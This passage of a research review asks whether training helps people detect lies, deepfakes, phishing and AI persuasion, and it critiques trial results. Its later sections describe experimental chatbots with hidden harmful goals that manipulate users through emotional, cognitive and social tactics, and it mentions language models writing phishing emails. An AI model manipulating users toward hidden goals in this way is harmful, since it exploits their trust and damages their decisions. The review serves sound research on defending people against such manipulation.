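Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a given point, and the formula assumes that the cue is normally distributed with the same spread among liars and truth-tellers. One meta-analysis found that liars' voices are 0.21 standard deviations higher in pitch, so someone judging by pitch alone could be right at most 54% of the time. Another found that liars move their hands and fingers less, by 0.38 standard deviations, for which the limit is 58%. Some courses taught people to look for the opposite of what liars do. Hartwig and Bond therefore expect that interviews designed to make liars and truth-tellers behave differently would improve lie detection more than better lessons on cues would.

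Weak cues can make people feel well informed. Suppose a course teaches ten signs of lying, and each appears independently in 20% of truthful people and 25% of liars. An observer would find at least one sign in 89% of truthful people and 94% of liars. She would have reasons to suspect almost anyone, but those reasons would be weak evidence of lying. This could explain why Kassin and Fong's trained observers gave more reasons and felt surer than untrained ones. More information did not help in the confession study either. Participants who only heard the confessions were right 59.3% of the time, against 47.8% for those who also saw them, and the two groups were about equally confident.

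A course in reading very brief facial expressions has a similar problem. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to this course, a bogus course or no course, then had them judge five videos. The people who took the real course did no better than the others at detecting lies.

Feedback could correct misplaced confidence, but people who judge lies for a living rarely get reliable feedback. A detective may never learn whether a suspect she released was guilty. If she decides a suspect is lying and interrogates him until he confesses, the confession will seem to prove her right, even if it is false. Kassin and colleagues note that 20–25% of people later exonerated by DNA evidence had fully or partially confessed. Such feedback can make a detective more confident in a method that doesn't work.

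Even accurate feedback does little alone. In the studies that Hauch and colleagues combined, telling people whether each judgment was right improved accuracy by 0.19 standard deviations, and that effect disappeared when one unusually successful study was excluded. The three studies that added lessons on cues to the feedback found gains of 0.49 to 1.50 standard deviations. Three studies are too few to establish that adding lessons helps, but it makes sense that people learn more from their mistakes when they know what they should have looked for.

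The length and format of a course may matter too. Courses of 5–20 minutes had no reliable effect, while those of 21–60 minutes improved accuracy by 0.39 standard deviations. Courses that relied only on a lecture or video did not help. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, but these results give some reason to doubt that a brief video would teach people to detect lies.

### Deepfake faces, voices and videos

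Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos that AI has generated or altered to look or sound real. In 2021, Köbis and colleagues reported that people could not reliably detect deepfake videos but believed they could. More recent work suggests that this confidence is quite general. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 172 people judged faces and voices without any training. Their ability to detect one kind of fake did not amount to a general ability, but their confidence in judging faces explained 66% of the variation in their confidence in judging voices. A course on fake faces could therefore make people more confident about judging voices, even though it didn't teach them how.

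Training is more likely to work for synthetic faces than for lies, because image generators often leave visible flaws. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*) gave people a lesson of about five minutes, which showed them flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth and then let them practise on ten faces with feedback. Without the lesson, ordinary participants recognised only about three in ten synthetic faces. The lesson raised performance above chance, and it helped even when participants had to choose which of two faces was synthetic, a test in which greater suspicion can't improve the score. It helped people with exceptional face recognition about as much as everyone else.

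Other results are mixed. Gray and colleagues describe one earlier trial in which cues and feedback together raised accuracy by about 10 points, and another in which advice about flaws did not significantly improve it. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), Rehman, Meier and colleagues randomly assigned 184 people to a lesson on flaws or a coffee break. The lesson helped people recognise synthetic faces but also led them to reject more real ones.

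Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, measured confidence as well as accuracy. Each of their 524 participants judged real faces and faces from one of five image generators, before and after training. Some took a general course on flaws found across all five generators, and others took a shorter course on the flaws of the generator whose images they would judge. Both courses included practice questions with explanations. The table shows the share of correct answers when people judged one image at a time.

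| Image generator | General course | Matched course |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

Accuracy, averaged over the five generators, rose about 3 points with the general course and 12 with the matched one. Confidence rose from 3.49 to 3.57 on a five-point scale with the general course, which could be due to chance, and from 3.41 to 3.78 with the matched one. People therefore gained more confidence from the course that taught them more, which counts against the idea that training inflates confidence regardless of its quality. The study had no untrained group, so some of both gains may have come from practice.

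Accuracy fell among people who took the general course and then judged images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, and they became more likely to call real faces fake. Guo and colleagues did not report confidence separately for this group, but in their feedback survey, about 90% of all participants thought the training had improved their ability. The general-course groups for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, whose average accuracy fell or barely changed, together had 109 members. Even if everyone who doubted the training belonged to those two groups, about half of the 109 must have believed it had helped them.

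Five months later, 342 participants returned. Their accuracy had not reliably declined, though most of the evidence comes from a test that reused the earlier images. The matched-course group's confidence, however, had fallen from 3.67 to 3.41.

Confidence and accuracy were on different scales, so these results don't show whether people were overconfident at any point. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used the same scale for both. Its 110 participants judged 40 videos as real or fake, were told the right answer after each one, and then judged the same videos again in a new order. They later did the same with a second set of 40 videos. After finishing each set, they rated their overall confidence from 0% to 100%.

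| Measure | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first viewing | 63.3% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy, second viewing | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Average accuracy | 65.6% | 63.8% |
| Confidence afterwards | 77.6% | 76.7% |
| Confidence minus average accuracy | 12.0 points | 12.8 points |

Participants overestimated their accuracy by about 12 points, even though they had just been told whether each of dozens of answers was right. The gap was still 9 or 10 points counting only the second viewing, when they did best. Evidently, this feedback isn't enough for people to judge their overall performance accurately. A score at the end might help more, but Hashmi and colleagues didn't test that.

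The gain in accuracy was small considering that people had already seen the answers. In the first set, 18% of judgments that were right on the first viewing were wrong on the second. Most of the improvement came from catching more fakes, while people still rejected about a quarter of the real videos. Practice on the first set did not appear to help with the second, where accuracy started slightly lower, although the second set may have been harder. Because participants rated their confidence only after both viewings, the experiment can't show whether the feedback changed it.

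Cues that are valid today may also stop working. Gray and colleagues taught people to look for misplaced teeth in faces from StyleGAN3. Guo and colleagues found such flaws in more than a fifth of the StyleGAN3 images they examined, but in none of their 100 images from GPT-5. Someone who had learned the older cue could see perfect teeth and become surer that a fake face was real. Overconfident people also seem less likely to verify information with outside sources, according to research cited in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026).

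### Detecting a fake and resisting manipulation

People who wonder whether a chatbot has manipulated them are judging their own minds rather than an object such as a deepfake. The confidence ratings in these experiments concern how well people can classify faces, videos or suspects. None of them measures how well people think they can resist manipulation, and the observers were not trying to resist any attempt to change their views.

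The cues people learn may not work on AI either. Lessons on the content of statements worked best against human liars, partly because true accounts tend to contain more detail than invented ones. A language model can produce as much plausible detail as a user asks for, so someone who treats detail as a sign of honesty could trust a false answer more.

Feedback is even harder to provide. Researchers know which videos are fake, so they can tell each viewer whether she was right. To tell a user how much a chatbot manipulated her, they would need to know what she would have believed without the conversation. A control group can show how much the chatbot changed people's beliefs on average, but not how much it changed any one person's.

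## Phishing training

Phishing is fraud by messages, usually emails, that trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. Many employers train staff against it by sending them harmless imitations, which has let researchers run trials with thousands of employees who were doing their normal jobs and did not know about the study. These are the largest trials of awareness training that measure what people do. Researchers can easily tell whether an employee typed a password into a fake login page, whereas they can rarely tell how much a conversation changed one person's mind. The trials measured how susceptible employees were but hardly ever how resistant they thought they were, so most of the evidence on confidence comes from a small questionnaire and a few interviews.

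### Embedded training

In embedded training, employees see teaching material as soon as they fail a simulated phishing test. Suppose an accountant receives an email asking her to confirm her company login, follows the link and enters her password. She then sees a page with a notice that the email was a test, an explanation of the signs she missed, and an optional video or quiz. Some trials count clicking the link as a failure, while others count only what Lain and colleagues call a "dangerous action", such as entering a password.

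Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed the method in the late 2000s, on the theory that people learn best by doing and from immediate feedback (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). It also shows people that they are vulnerable, which helped students in a study by Sagarin and colleagues resist misleading advertisements. Early laboratory studies found that the method worked. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on why people fall for phishing, concluded that it was more effective than other training because being fooled makes people more alert afterwards, but that current training did not protect people from attacks.

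### A trial in which training backfired

For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that employed more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, 14,733 randomly chosen employees each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them saw a training page if they performed a dangerous action, and the other half did not. A specialist firm had designed the page according to published guidelines, but employees didn't have to read it.

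The company also randomly divided the employees into three groups to test warnings at the top of the simulated emails. One group saw a short warning that the email looked suspicious, another saw a longer warning that gave reasons, and the third saw none. The table shows the results of both comparisons, which cover the same 4,885 dangerous actions. The percentages are approximate because they assume groups of equal size.

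| Condition | Dangerous actions | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| No training page | 2,155 | 3.7% |
| Training page | 2,730 | 4.6% |
| No warning | 2,994 | 7.6% |
| Short warning | 998 | 2.5% |
| Detailed warning | 893 | 2.3% |

Employees assigned to training performed 27% more dangerous actions than the others, although the difference was only about one per hundred emails. The training page could affect only people who had already failed a test, and repeat failures were indeed more common in the training group, where 801 people clicked on at least two of the emails, compared with 647 in the other group. Lain and colleagues caution that they tested one way of delivering voluntary training and that others might work better.

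Warnings cut dangerous actions by about two-thirds. Unlike a lesson, a warning appears while people are deciding what to do, so they don't have to remember anything. Adding reasons to the warning made no reliable difference. The company put warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so the trial doesn't show that warnings help people tell phishing from legitimate email. A real filter would also flag some legitimate emails, and employees might then reject those too or start ignoring the warnings, as users of a chatbot with built-in warnings might.

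### False security

To find out why training had backfired, Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly selected participants after the trial, and 151 completed it. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe. On another question, 40% said they had come to feel that the company was protecting them from bad emails.

These percentages come from very few people. Even if all 151 respondents had remembered the page, 43% would be only 65 people, and many respondents had probably never seen it. The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who kept failing.

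The full wording of the first answer was "I felt that the organization is protecting me online", which expresses trust in the employer more than in oneself. An employee could believe that the IT department stops every attack while knowing that a convincing email would fool her. If she predicted her own failures perfectly, she would have no overconfidence gap, but she would still see little reason to be careful. This false security can do the same harm as overconfidence, but researchers would not detect it by asking people about their own abilities. A course on AI manipulation could have a similar effect if users took it as a sign that the developer had the problem under control.

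In a later study at a Swiss company, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 employees after a trial with three simulated emails. Five of them had passed every test and 20 had failed at least two. The interviews revealed several kinds of misplaced confidence:

- Some employees took a test for a real attack and thought the training page was a security feature that had stopped it.
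- Some believed that real phishing hardly ever reached them at work. One was sure of never having received any there, despite having failed two of the three tests.
- Some thought that failing did not matter much, since most of the suspicious emails they saw were tests. One recalled being certain that two of the emails were bad and opening them anyway.

Lain and colleagues conclude that training can also make employees overconfident in their abilities. Their interviews support this less directly. The few interviewees who had read the training page said they already knew what it taught, although they had fallen for all three emails. They probably did know it, since most could describe the usual signs of phishing. If they made a mistake, it was thinking that this knowledge would protect them on a busy day.

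The interviews show that these beliefs exist, but not how common they are or whether training caused them. The company invited about 200 people, and only 25 agreed. Its simulated tests had been running for years, and the researchers did not compare the interviewees' beliefs with those of untrained people.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits*, by Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), looks for signs of false security in employees' behaviour. It analyses 17 simulated phishing campaigns that an American university ran on 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap seems to reflect lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1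 percentage points.

The increase was larger for employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page (8.0 points) than for those who left within ten seconds or let the page time out (6.9 points). Hydari and colleagues suggest that the page emboldened people because they clicked on a dangerous link and only received a friendly lesson. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how anyone felt. Employees also chose how long to stay on the page, and people who read whatever a link brings up may already be more inclined to click on links.

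The estimated increase fell to 1.3 points for pages that appealed to emotion or explained the mental shortcuts behind the mistake, and almost to zero for pages that also urged people to report suspicious emails. This fits the earlier suggestion that people who learn they have been fooled need something specific to do next time. But the university did not assign the designs at random, so the emails used with them may explain part of the difference.

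### Reminders and content

The 2024 trial at the Swiss company found that training helped. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned 4,554 employees to nine groups and sent each person three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some groups saw a training page immediately after failing a test, and others received a link to it the next morning. Some received an email, copied to their manager, that threatened a compulsory course if they failed again. This email either replaced the training or accompanied it. People in the control group were not told that they had failed.

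The table covers employees who entered their login details on at least one of the fake sites, and shows how many did so repeatedly.

| What happened after a failure | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Immediate training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Threat | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Immediate training page and threat | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

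The immediate training page produced a statistically significant reduction in repeated failures, but the numbers are small. Most of the difference came from the employees who failed all three tests, of whom there were about ten in the control group and one in the training-page group. The threat worked at least as well, even though the first threatening email taught nothing about phishing. Adding the training page to the threat had no clear added benefit.

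Lain and colleagues conclude that training works because it reminds people of the danger, not because of what it teaches. The interviews support this. Almost all the interviewees who had seen the page closed it without reading it, often for lack of time, and many said the periodic reminder was what helped. But no group received only a reminder. Employees who got the threat also learned that they had been fooled, had a compulsory course to avoid, and had a manager who knew about their mistake. Any of these could have made them more careful.

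If reminders wear off quickly, that could help explain why the two trials disagree. Employees in the shorter trial received their next test within weeks, when they may still have been alert, while tests in the 15-month trial were further apart. Lain and colleagues suggest this as a reason some trials find no benefit. Fading reminders would not explain why training increased failures in the longer trial. False security may have caused that increase, but this is unproven.

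A reminder may also be less likely than a lesson to inflate confidence, because it gives people no new skill to feel proud of. The trial can't test this because it recorded clicks, passwords and reports, but not how well employees expected to do.

### Time spent on training

The trial by Ho and colleagues shows how rarely people pay attention to embedded training. It followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, through eight monthly phishing tests in 2023. The provider randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. Each kind was either a fixed page or an interactive exercise, and covered either phishing in general or the email that had just fooled the employee. Control group employees who clicked on a link saw an ordinary error message.

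The trial used ten lures, the stories used in phishing emails to get people to click. The table shows how often employees clicked on some of them. The figures for training are averages of the four trained groups.

| Lure | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Change to building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
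| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten lures | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Training reduced clicks by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The sample was large enough for Ho and colleagues to be confident that the benefit was real, but the choice of lure mattered far more. An employer that sent a hard-to-spot phishing email in January and an easy-to-spot one in June could see failures fall by 90% even if employees had learned nothing.

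More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the group, 37% to 51% of sessions registered no time, although software that blocks the timer may account for some of those. Employees completed only 24% of sessions. They were no less likely to complete repeat sessions than first ones, so boredom with repeated training does not seem to explain the low completion rate. Volunteers in earlier laboratory studies often spent several minutes on the material, which may be why those studies found larger benefits.

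Employees who completed at least one interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received such exercises but never completed one. The exercises may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely both to finish exercises and to avoid phishing. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who completed a static training page did no better than those who didn't. If carefulness explained the whole difference, they argue, people who completed the static page should also have done better.

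That argument is weaker than it looks, because finishing the interactive exercise may be a better sign of a careful person than finishing a fixed page. The exercise made people answer every question, whereas the fixed page only required them to click a button at the bottom. A fairer comparison includes everyone assigned to each format, whether or not they finished. Averaged over the ten lures, the published failure rates were 12.0% for the two interactive groups and 12.1% for the two fixed-page groups. But so few people finished the exercises that even a real benefit would hardly change these averages.

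Each additional fixed-page session that people completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Only people who keep failing get the chance to complete several sessions, so the increase may not mean that training makes people careless. Ho and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier failures, but this may not fully remove the problem.

The trial also shows that passing a few tests is weak evidence of resistance. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked on a phishing link, but by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once. Hundreds of people passed seven tests in a row and failed the last. Before that failure they had good reason to feel confident, and they had received no embedded training because only people who fail a test get it.

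### Compulsory training

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) describes a compulsory training programme at 20 companies belonging to one European group. Over a year, more than 1,300 employees received about 13,000 simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicked on a link, downloaded an attachment or submitted information had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

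The programme had no untrained control group, so the failure rate without the course is unknown. The emails also changed from month to month. The most successful, a fake notification from the project-management tool Jira, fooled 36% of recipients, while two others fooled nobody. A change in the mix of emails could by itself have halved the failure rate or hidden an even larger improvement.

Tóth and colleagues also found that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail again, and they conclude that training made people 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. That does not follow, because when failures are rare, most people who fail once will not fail again even if they learn nothing. For example, if every employee had a 5% chance of failing each of ten tests, about 40% would fail at least once, and 79% of those would fail exactly once. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, where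 half the staff saw no training page, 69% of the people who clicked on an email did so only once.

New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of failures, which is a better sign that the programme helped. Newcomers' unfamiliarity with their company's ordinary emails could also explain the difference.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, by Rozema and Davis (2025), reports a controlled trial of compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. In the trial, 6,023 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, another 6,026 did the same and also practised on sample emails, and 462 received no training until after the study. Each employee then got one simulated phishing email within three months. Click rates were 10.6% with lectures, 10.4% with added practice and 9.8% without training. Training did not reliably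 increase the share of people who reported the email either.

The title claims more than this result can show. The control group was so small that the difference between trained and untrained employees is uncertain by nearly 3 percentage points in either direction. The data are therefore compatible with the 1.7-point benefit that Ho and colleagues found, but also with no benefit or some harm.

Rozema and Davis also rated the difficulty of their emails on a scale from NIST, the American standards agency. The scale is based on how many telltale signs an email contains and how well it fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy emails, 8.7% of medium ones and 15.0% of hard ones. The effect of training was 9 to 10 points more favourable for hard emails than for easy ones, so training may have helped where people most needed it. But probably fewer than 200 untrained employees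 received a hard email, and the trial found no benefit overall. A trial with a larger control group should test the result for hard emails before anyone relies on it.

Compulsory courses have not clearly helped the most vulnerable employees. In the 2024 trial at the Swiss company, people who failed twice after receiving threats had to take a course, but they did not do reliably better afterwards than similar people who did not take one. Only about 20 people were in that position, so the trial could have missed even a large benefit. A research review by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive describes a larger study of more than 5,400 employees at an American healthcare organisation. Employees who clicked on at least five of the first 15 simulated emails had to take a course, but it had no substantial effect on their click rates.

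### AI-written phishing

Most of these trials used emails that people had written to look like ordinary mass phishing. Attackers can now use language models to write messages that have no spelling mistakes and are adapted to each recipient's job. Rozema and Davis therefore question whether the NIST scale, which relies partly on visible flaws, will remain useful. They also ask researchers to test whether training prepares people for AI-written emails.

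Flawless phishing emails pose the same problem for training as flawless fake faces, because an employee who has learned to look for clumsy language may take good writing as a sign of honesty. Training people to notice less superficial signs, such as an unexpected request for a password, should work better against these emails.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examines how much attackers gain by including details about a person's workplace. Participants read AI-written messages based on four levels of workplace detail, rated how convincing each message was and said how they would respond. More detail does not necessarily help an attacker, because a wrong or unusual detail can give the message away. The study measured judgments and stated intentions, so its results may not match what people do with an email during a working day.

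In the trial by Tóth and colleagues, phishing emails succeeded slightly more often when they seemed to come from inside the company, used personal information or appealed to people's helpfulness. Urgency and appeals to authority, which many courses emphasise, made no reliable difference. All these relationships were weak, and employees may have resisted urgent emails because earlier training had warned them about urgency. Even so, a course that taught people to look mainly for pressure could leave them unprepared for a friendly, well-informed request, which a language model can easily write.

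### Confidence and conduct

Cybersecurity Dive also describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 69 studies by researchers at Leiden University, which found that training substantially improved people's knowledge and attitudes but barely changed their behaviour. This gap could easily lead to overconfidence. Employees who score higher on a security quiz have real evidence that they learned something, and they may reasonably but wrongly expect to click on fewer bad links. They may not expect this, however, because knowing more about phishing can also make people more worried about it.

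People may be overconfident even without training. *SoK* reports that studies have usually found that users overestimate their ability to detect phishing, and that this overconfidence can make them pay less attention to their email. The problem would therefore persist if training left their confidence unchanged and did little to improve their behaviour.

However, as in some of the lie-detection research, people are somewhat more confident when they are right. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people sorted phishing emails from honest ones and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 80.1 when they were right and 70.3 when they were wrong. An employee who feels unsure about an email therefore has good reason to check it, but feeling fairly sure is poor protection, since people felt that way about many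 of their mistakes. These ratings again measure confidence in single judgments, not how well employees think they would notice phishing while busy with something else.

Making people less confident is not always an improvement. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) notes that an employee may correctly recognise a phishing email but not report it for lack of confidence. She needs to learn how good her judgment already is, and more practice at detection would not teach her that. Someone who misses many attacks but feels certain of catching them needs to learn how often she is wrong. An employer that records only clicks can't tell which lesson each employee needs.

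Some researchers would rather improve training than abandon it. Arun Vishwanath, who studies behaviour and cybersecurity, told Cybersecurity Dive that current programmes fail because they don't address habits or mistaken beliefs about risk. Kari Kostiainen, who worked on both trials by Lain and colleagues, would put less emphasis on tricking employees and more on reminders and reporting. Reporting can help protect a company even when some employees are fooled. In the 15-month trial, about 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes, early enough to warn others if the attack had been real.

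The large randomised trials show fairly consistently that ordinary phishing training improves employees' behaviour a little at best and occasionally makes it worse. They provide almost no evidence about overconfidence, because none of them measured how many of the upcoming tests employees expected to fail.

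## Training and warnings against AI persuasion

Trials of protection against AI persuasion are newer and smaller than the phishing trials, and most of them also don't compare how well people think they can resist with how well they do. One trial, however, asked people how well they could resist AI before testing them.

### Playing the part of a language model

In that trial, *Train Yourself as an LLM*, 274 American adults either took a 15-minute lesson called LLMimic or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. In the lesson, participants play the role of a language model in training. They guess the next word of a sentence, imitate sample answers to questions, and then choose between two acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. Part of the lesson is about manipulation. Participants see examples of manipulative language, write persuasive messages about losing weight, and learn how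 models use emotion and personal details to persuade people.

Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted one marked "featured". The researchers told participants that no money would change hands but asked them to act as if it would. This trial, unlike those of inoculation by chatbot, tested people against an AI that could reply to them.

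| What the chatbot wanted | People | Said yes after the video | Said yes after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donation to charity | 106 | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no cause | 76 | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| A booking at the featured hotel | 92 | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 274 | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The researchers report that the lesson cut the odds of giving in by 42%, but the share of people who gave in fell by only about a fifth, from 59% to 48%. The evidence is also thin. The 42% figure comes from a model that adjusts for education, trust in AI and other differences between participants, and its p-value is 0.045, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Without adjustment, the reduction in the odds is 36%, with a p-value of about 0.06. Part of the raw 11-point difference arose because the lesson group happened to include fewer people who met the charity's chatbot, which was the most successful. With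 the same mix of chatbots in both groups, the difference would be about 9 points. The lesson did not show a reliable effect against any of the three chatbots individually.

The lesson also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, from 51.4 to 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70. But people who rated their literacy higher were no less likely to give in, so the higher ratings don't explain why the lesson helped. Trust in AI doesn't explain it either, because it fell by about the same amount in both groups. Researchers often judge AI literacy courses by such self-ratings alone, but on this evidence the ratings are a poor measure of how well people can resist AI persuasion.

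The participants met the chatbot minutes after the lesson, so the lesson may have worked mainly as a reminder, as phishing training seems to. The researchers did not retest anyone later.

### Discernment or general wariness

A lesson that makes people refuse more requests helps only if they refuse the ones they should. The researchers acknowledge that LLMimic may have built a general resistance to both good and bad persuasion. Compliance fell by 6.7 points for the charity and by 6.2 points for the chatbot that asked for money for no charitable cause.

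A rough check is to apply signal detection theory, counting a refusal of the baseless request as a hit and a refusal of the charity as a false alarm. Hits rose from 68% to 74%, and false alarms from 24% to 31%. Discrimination (d′) hardly changed, from 1.16 to 1.14, while response bias (*c*) fell from 0.12 to −0.07. By this measure, people became warier but no better at telling the two requests apart. The check is rough because different people talked to the two chatbots, and a person can have good reasons not to give to charity.

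The amounts people gave look more like discernment. Among people who agreed to donate to the charity, those who had taken the lesson gave an average of $71.81, against $62.54 for those who had watched the video. Among people who paid the scammer, a chatbot with no cause, the averages were $43.18 after the lesson and $60.82 after the video. If everyone who refused is counted as giving nothing, the average donation to the charity was $49.71 after the lesson and $47.48 after the video, and the average payment to the scammer was $11.31 and $19.68. By this measure, the lesson would have reduced payments to the scammer by about two-fifths without reducing donations to the charity. But only 11 people in each group paid the scammer, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

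The hotel chatbot is harder to classify. The researchers describe it as ethical, but when they had GPT-4o sort its sentences by technique, 15% appealed to scarcity and 23% used what they call information bias, so ignoring its recommendation may have been wise. People who had taken the lesson were less likely to choose the featured hotel, but they felt better informed about their decision (6.17 against 5.31 on a scale from 1 to 7) and had a more favourable attitude to AI persuasion in general (5.11 against 4.07). The researchers see such ratings as a sign that people could still recognise an honest chatbot. The ratings could also mean that trained people felt more at ease with a chatbot that was pressuring them.

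### How well people thought they could resist

The literacy questionnaire contained two statements about perceived resistance. Participants rated them from 1 to 7 after the lesson or video and before they used the chatbot.

| Statement | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| "I realize if AI is influencing me in my everyday decisions" | 5.42 | 5.53 |
| "I can prevent AI from influencing me in my everyday decisions" | 5.37 | 5.50 |

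Both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.38 and 0.35), but agreement with a statement about being able to explain how AI is trained rose from 4.41 to 5.51. People became much more confident in their knowledge of what the lesson taught, but not clearly more confident that they could resist AI.

A trial of this size could still have missed a modest increase. The published figures for the second statement are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.4 points (a third of a standard deviation), so a large rise is unlikely. The *Bad News* game raised players' confidence in their judgments of tweets by half a standard deviation, although that was a different question.

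If perceived resistance stayed about the same while fewer people gave in, the lesson would have slightly reduced overconfidence. That is only a guess at the direction, because perceived resistance and giving in were measured on different scales. The statements also concerned everyday decisions, so people may have
 pictured advertisements or search results more readily than a chatbot begging them for money.

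Another weakness of the comparison is that the video also discussed the limits of AI, so both lessons may have made people more confident. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of the two lessons, but researchers would need a rating from before the lessons, or a group that had neither, to tell whether confidence rose in both groups.

Participants also rated afterwards whether their decision reflected their own judgment or the chatbot's influence. On average they leaned clearly towards their own judgment, at 5.58 after the video and 5.79 after the lesson. Of the 48 people who took the featured hotel and explained why, only seven mentioned the chatbot. Most of the others gave practical reasons, such as price or amenities. Some of them would surely have picked that hotel anyway, but research on the introspection illusion suggests that people swayed by the recommendation would give the same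 kinds of reasons.

### Labelling manipulation as it happens

A label can appear right beside the manipulation, so people don't have to remember a lesson when they need it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a chat window that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation. Each of 488 Americans chose an everyday question to discuss with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The chatbot used at most one tactic in each reply and backed off when the user resisted.

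About half the participants had the labels. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and showed them how to use the labels. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be affecting them, and the hidden goal it might serve.

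Participants rated how true they thought a statement on their topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, and those with labels moved 3.3 points. Smith and colleagues estimated the difference at 12.1 points after adjusting for the topic (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This evidence is much firmer than that from the LLMimic trial.

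The labels may have worked so well because they gave users more information than most warnings do. Wilson and Brekke argued that people must know which way an influence pushed them before they can correct for it. The labels showed users the direction by naming the hidden goal, and they appeared in time for users to discount what they had just read. People without labels tended to trust the chatbot, rating their agreement that it had good intentions at 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 among people with labels.

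Even so, users who had seen the labels often went along with the chatbot. Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages those users wrote and found that they went along with it in 41%, disputed its arguments in 28%, and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%. The labels also changed people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but their intention to follow its advice by only 0.52. People who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further towards its goal (a correlation of 0.28), though they may have argued less because they already agreed.

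Every chatbot in the trial was manipulative, so the trial didn't test whether people given labels would still accept sound advice from an honest one. The labels were also more reliable than any users are likely to get in practice, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. When two of them independently labelled 100 replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was at most 0.11. If researchers who study these tactics often disagree about where they occur, a short course is unlikely to teach users to spot them reliably.

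### Confidence in a belief and life without labels

Participants in the DISARM trial also rated their confidence in their belief before and after the conversation. It rose by nearly the same amount without labels (11.2 points) as with them (10.7 points). This doesn't show whether the labels made anyone overconfident about resisting manipulation, because someone can be almost certain that risky investments suit them and still expect that a good argument could change their mind.

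On average, people's confidence in their belief rose by the same amount whether they had moved three points or 15 towards a harmful goal. Feeling surer after talking to a chatbot is therefore no evidence that the conversation left a person better informed.

The trial also did not test whether people stayed protected once the labels were gone. The labels remained until the end of the only conversation, and users then saw a summary of the tactics just before they rated their beliefs again. Users may have learned to recognise the tactics, or they may have simply relied on the labels. A second conversation with a new chatbot and no labels would help show which.

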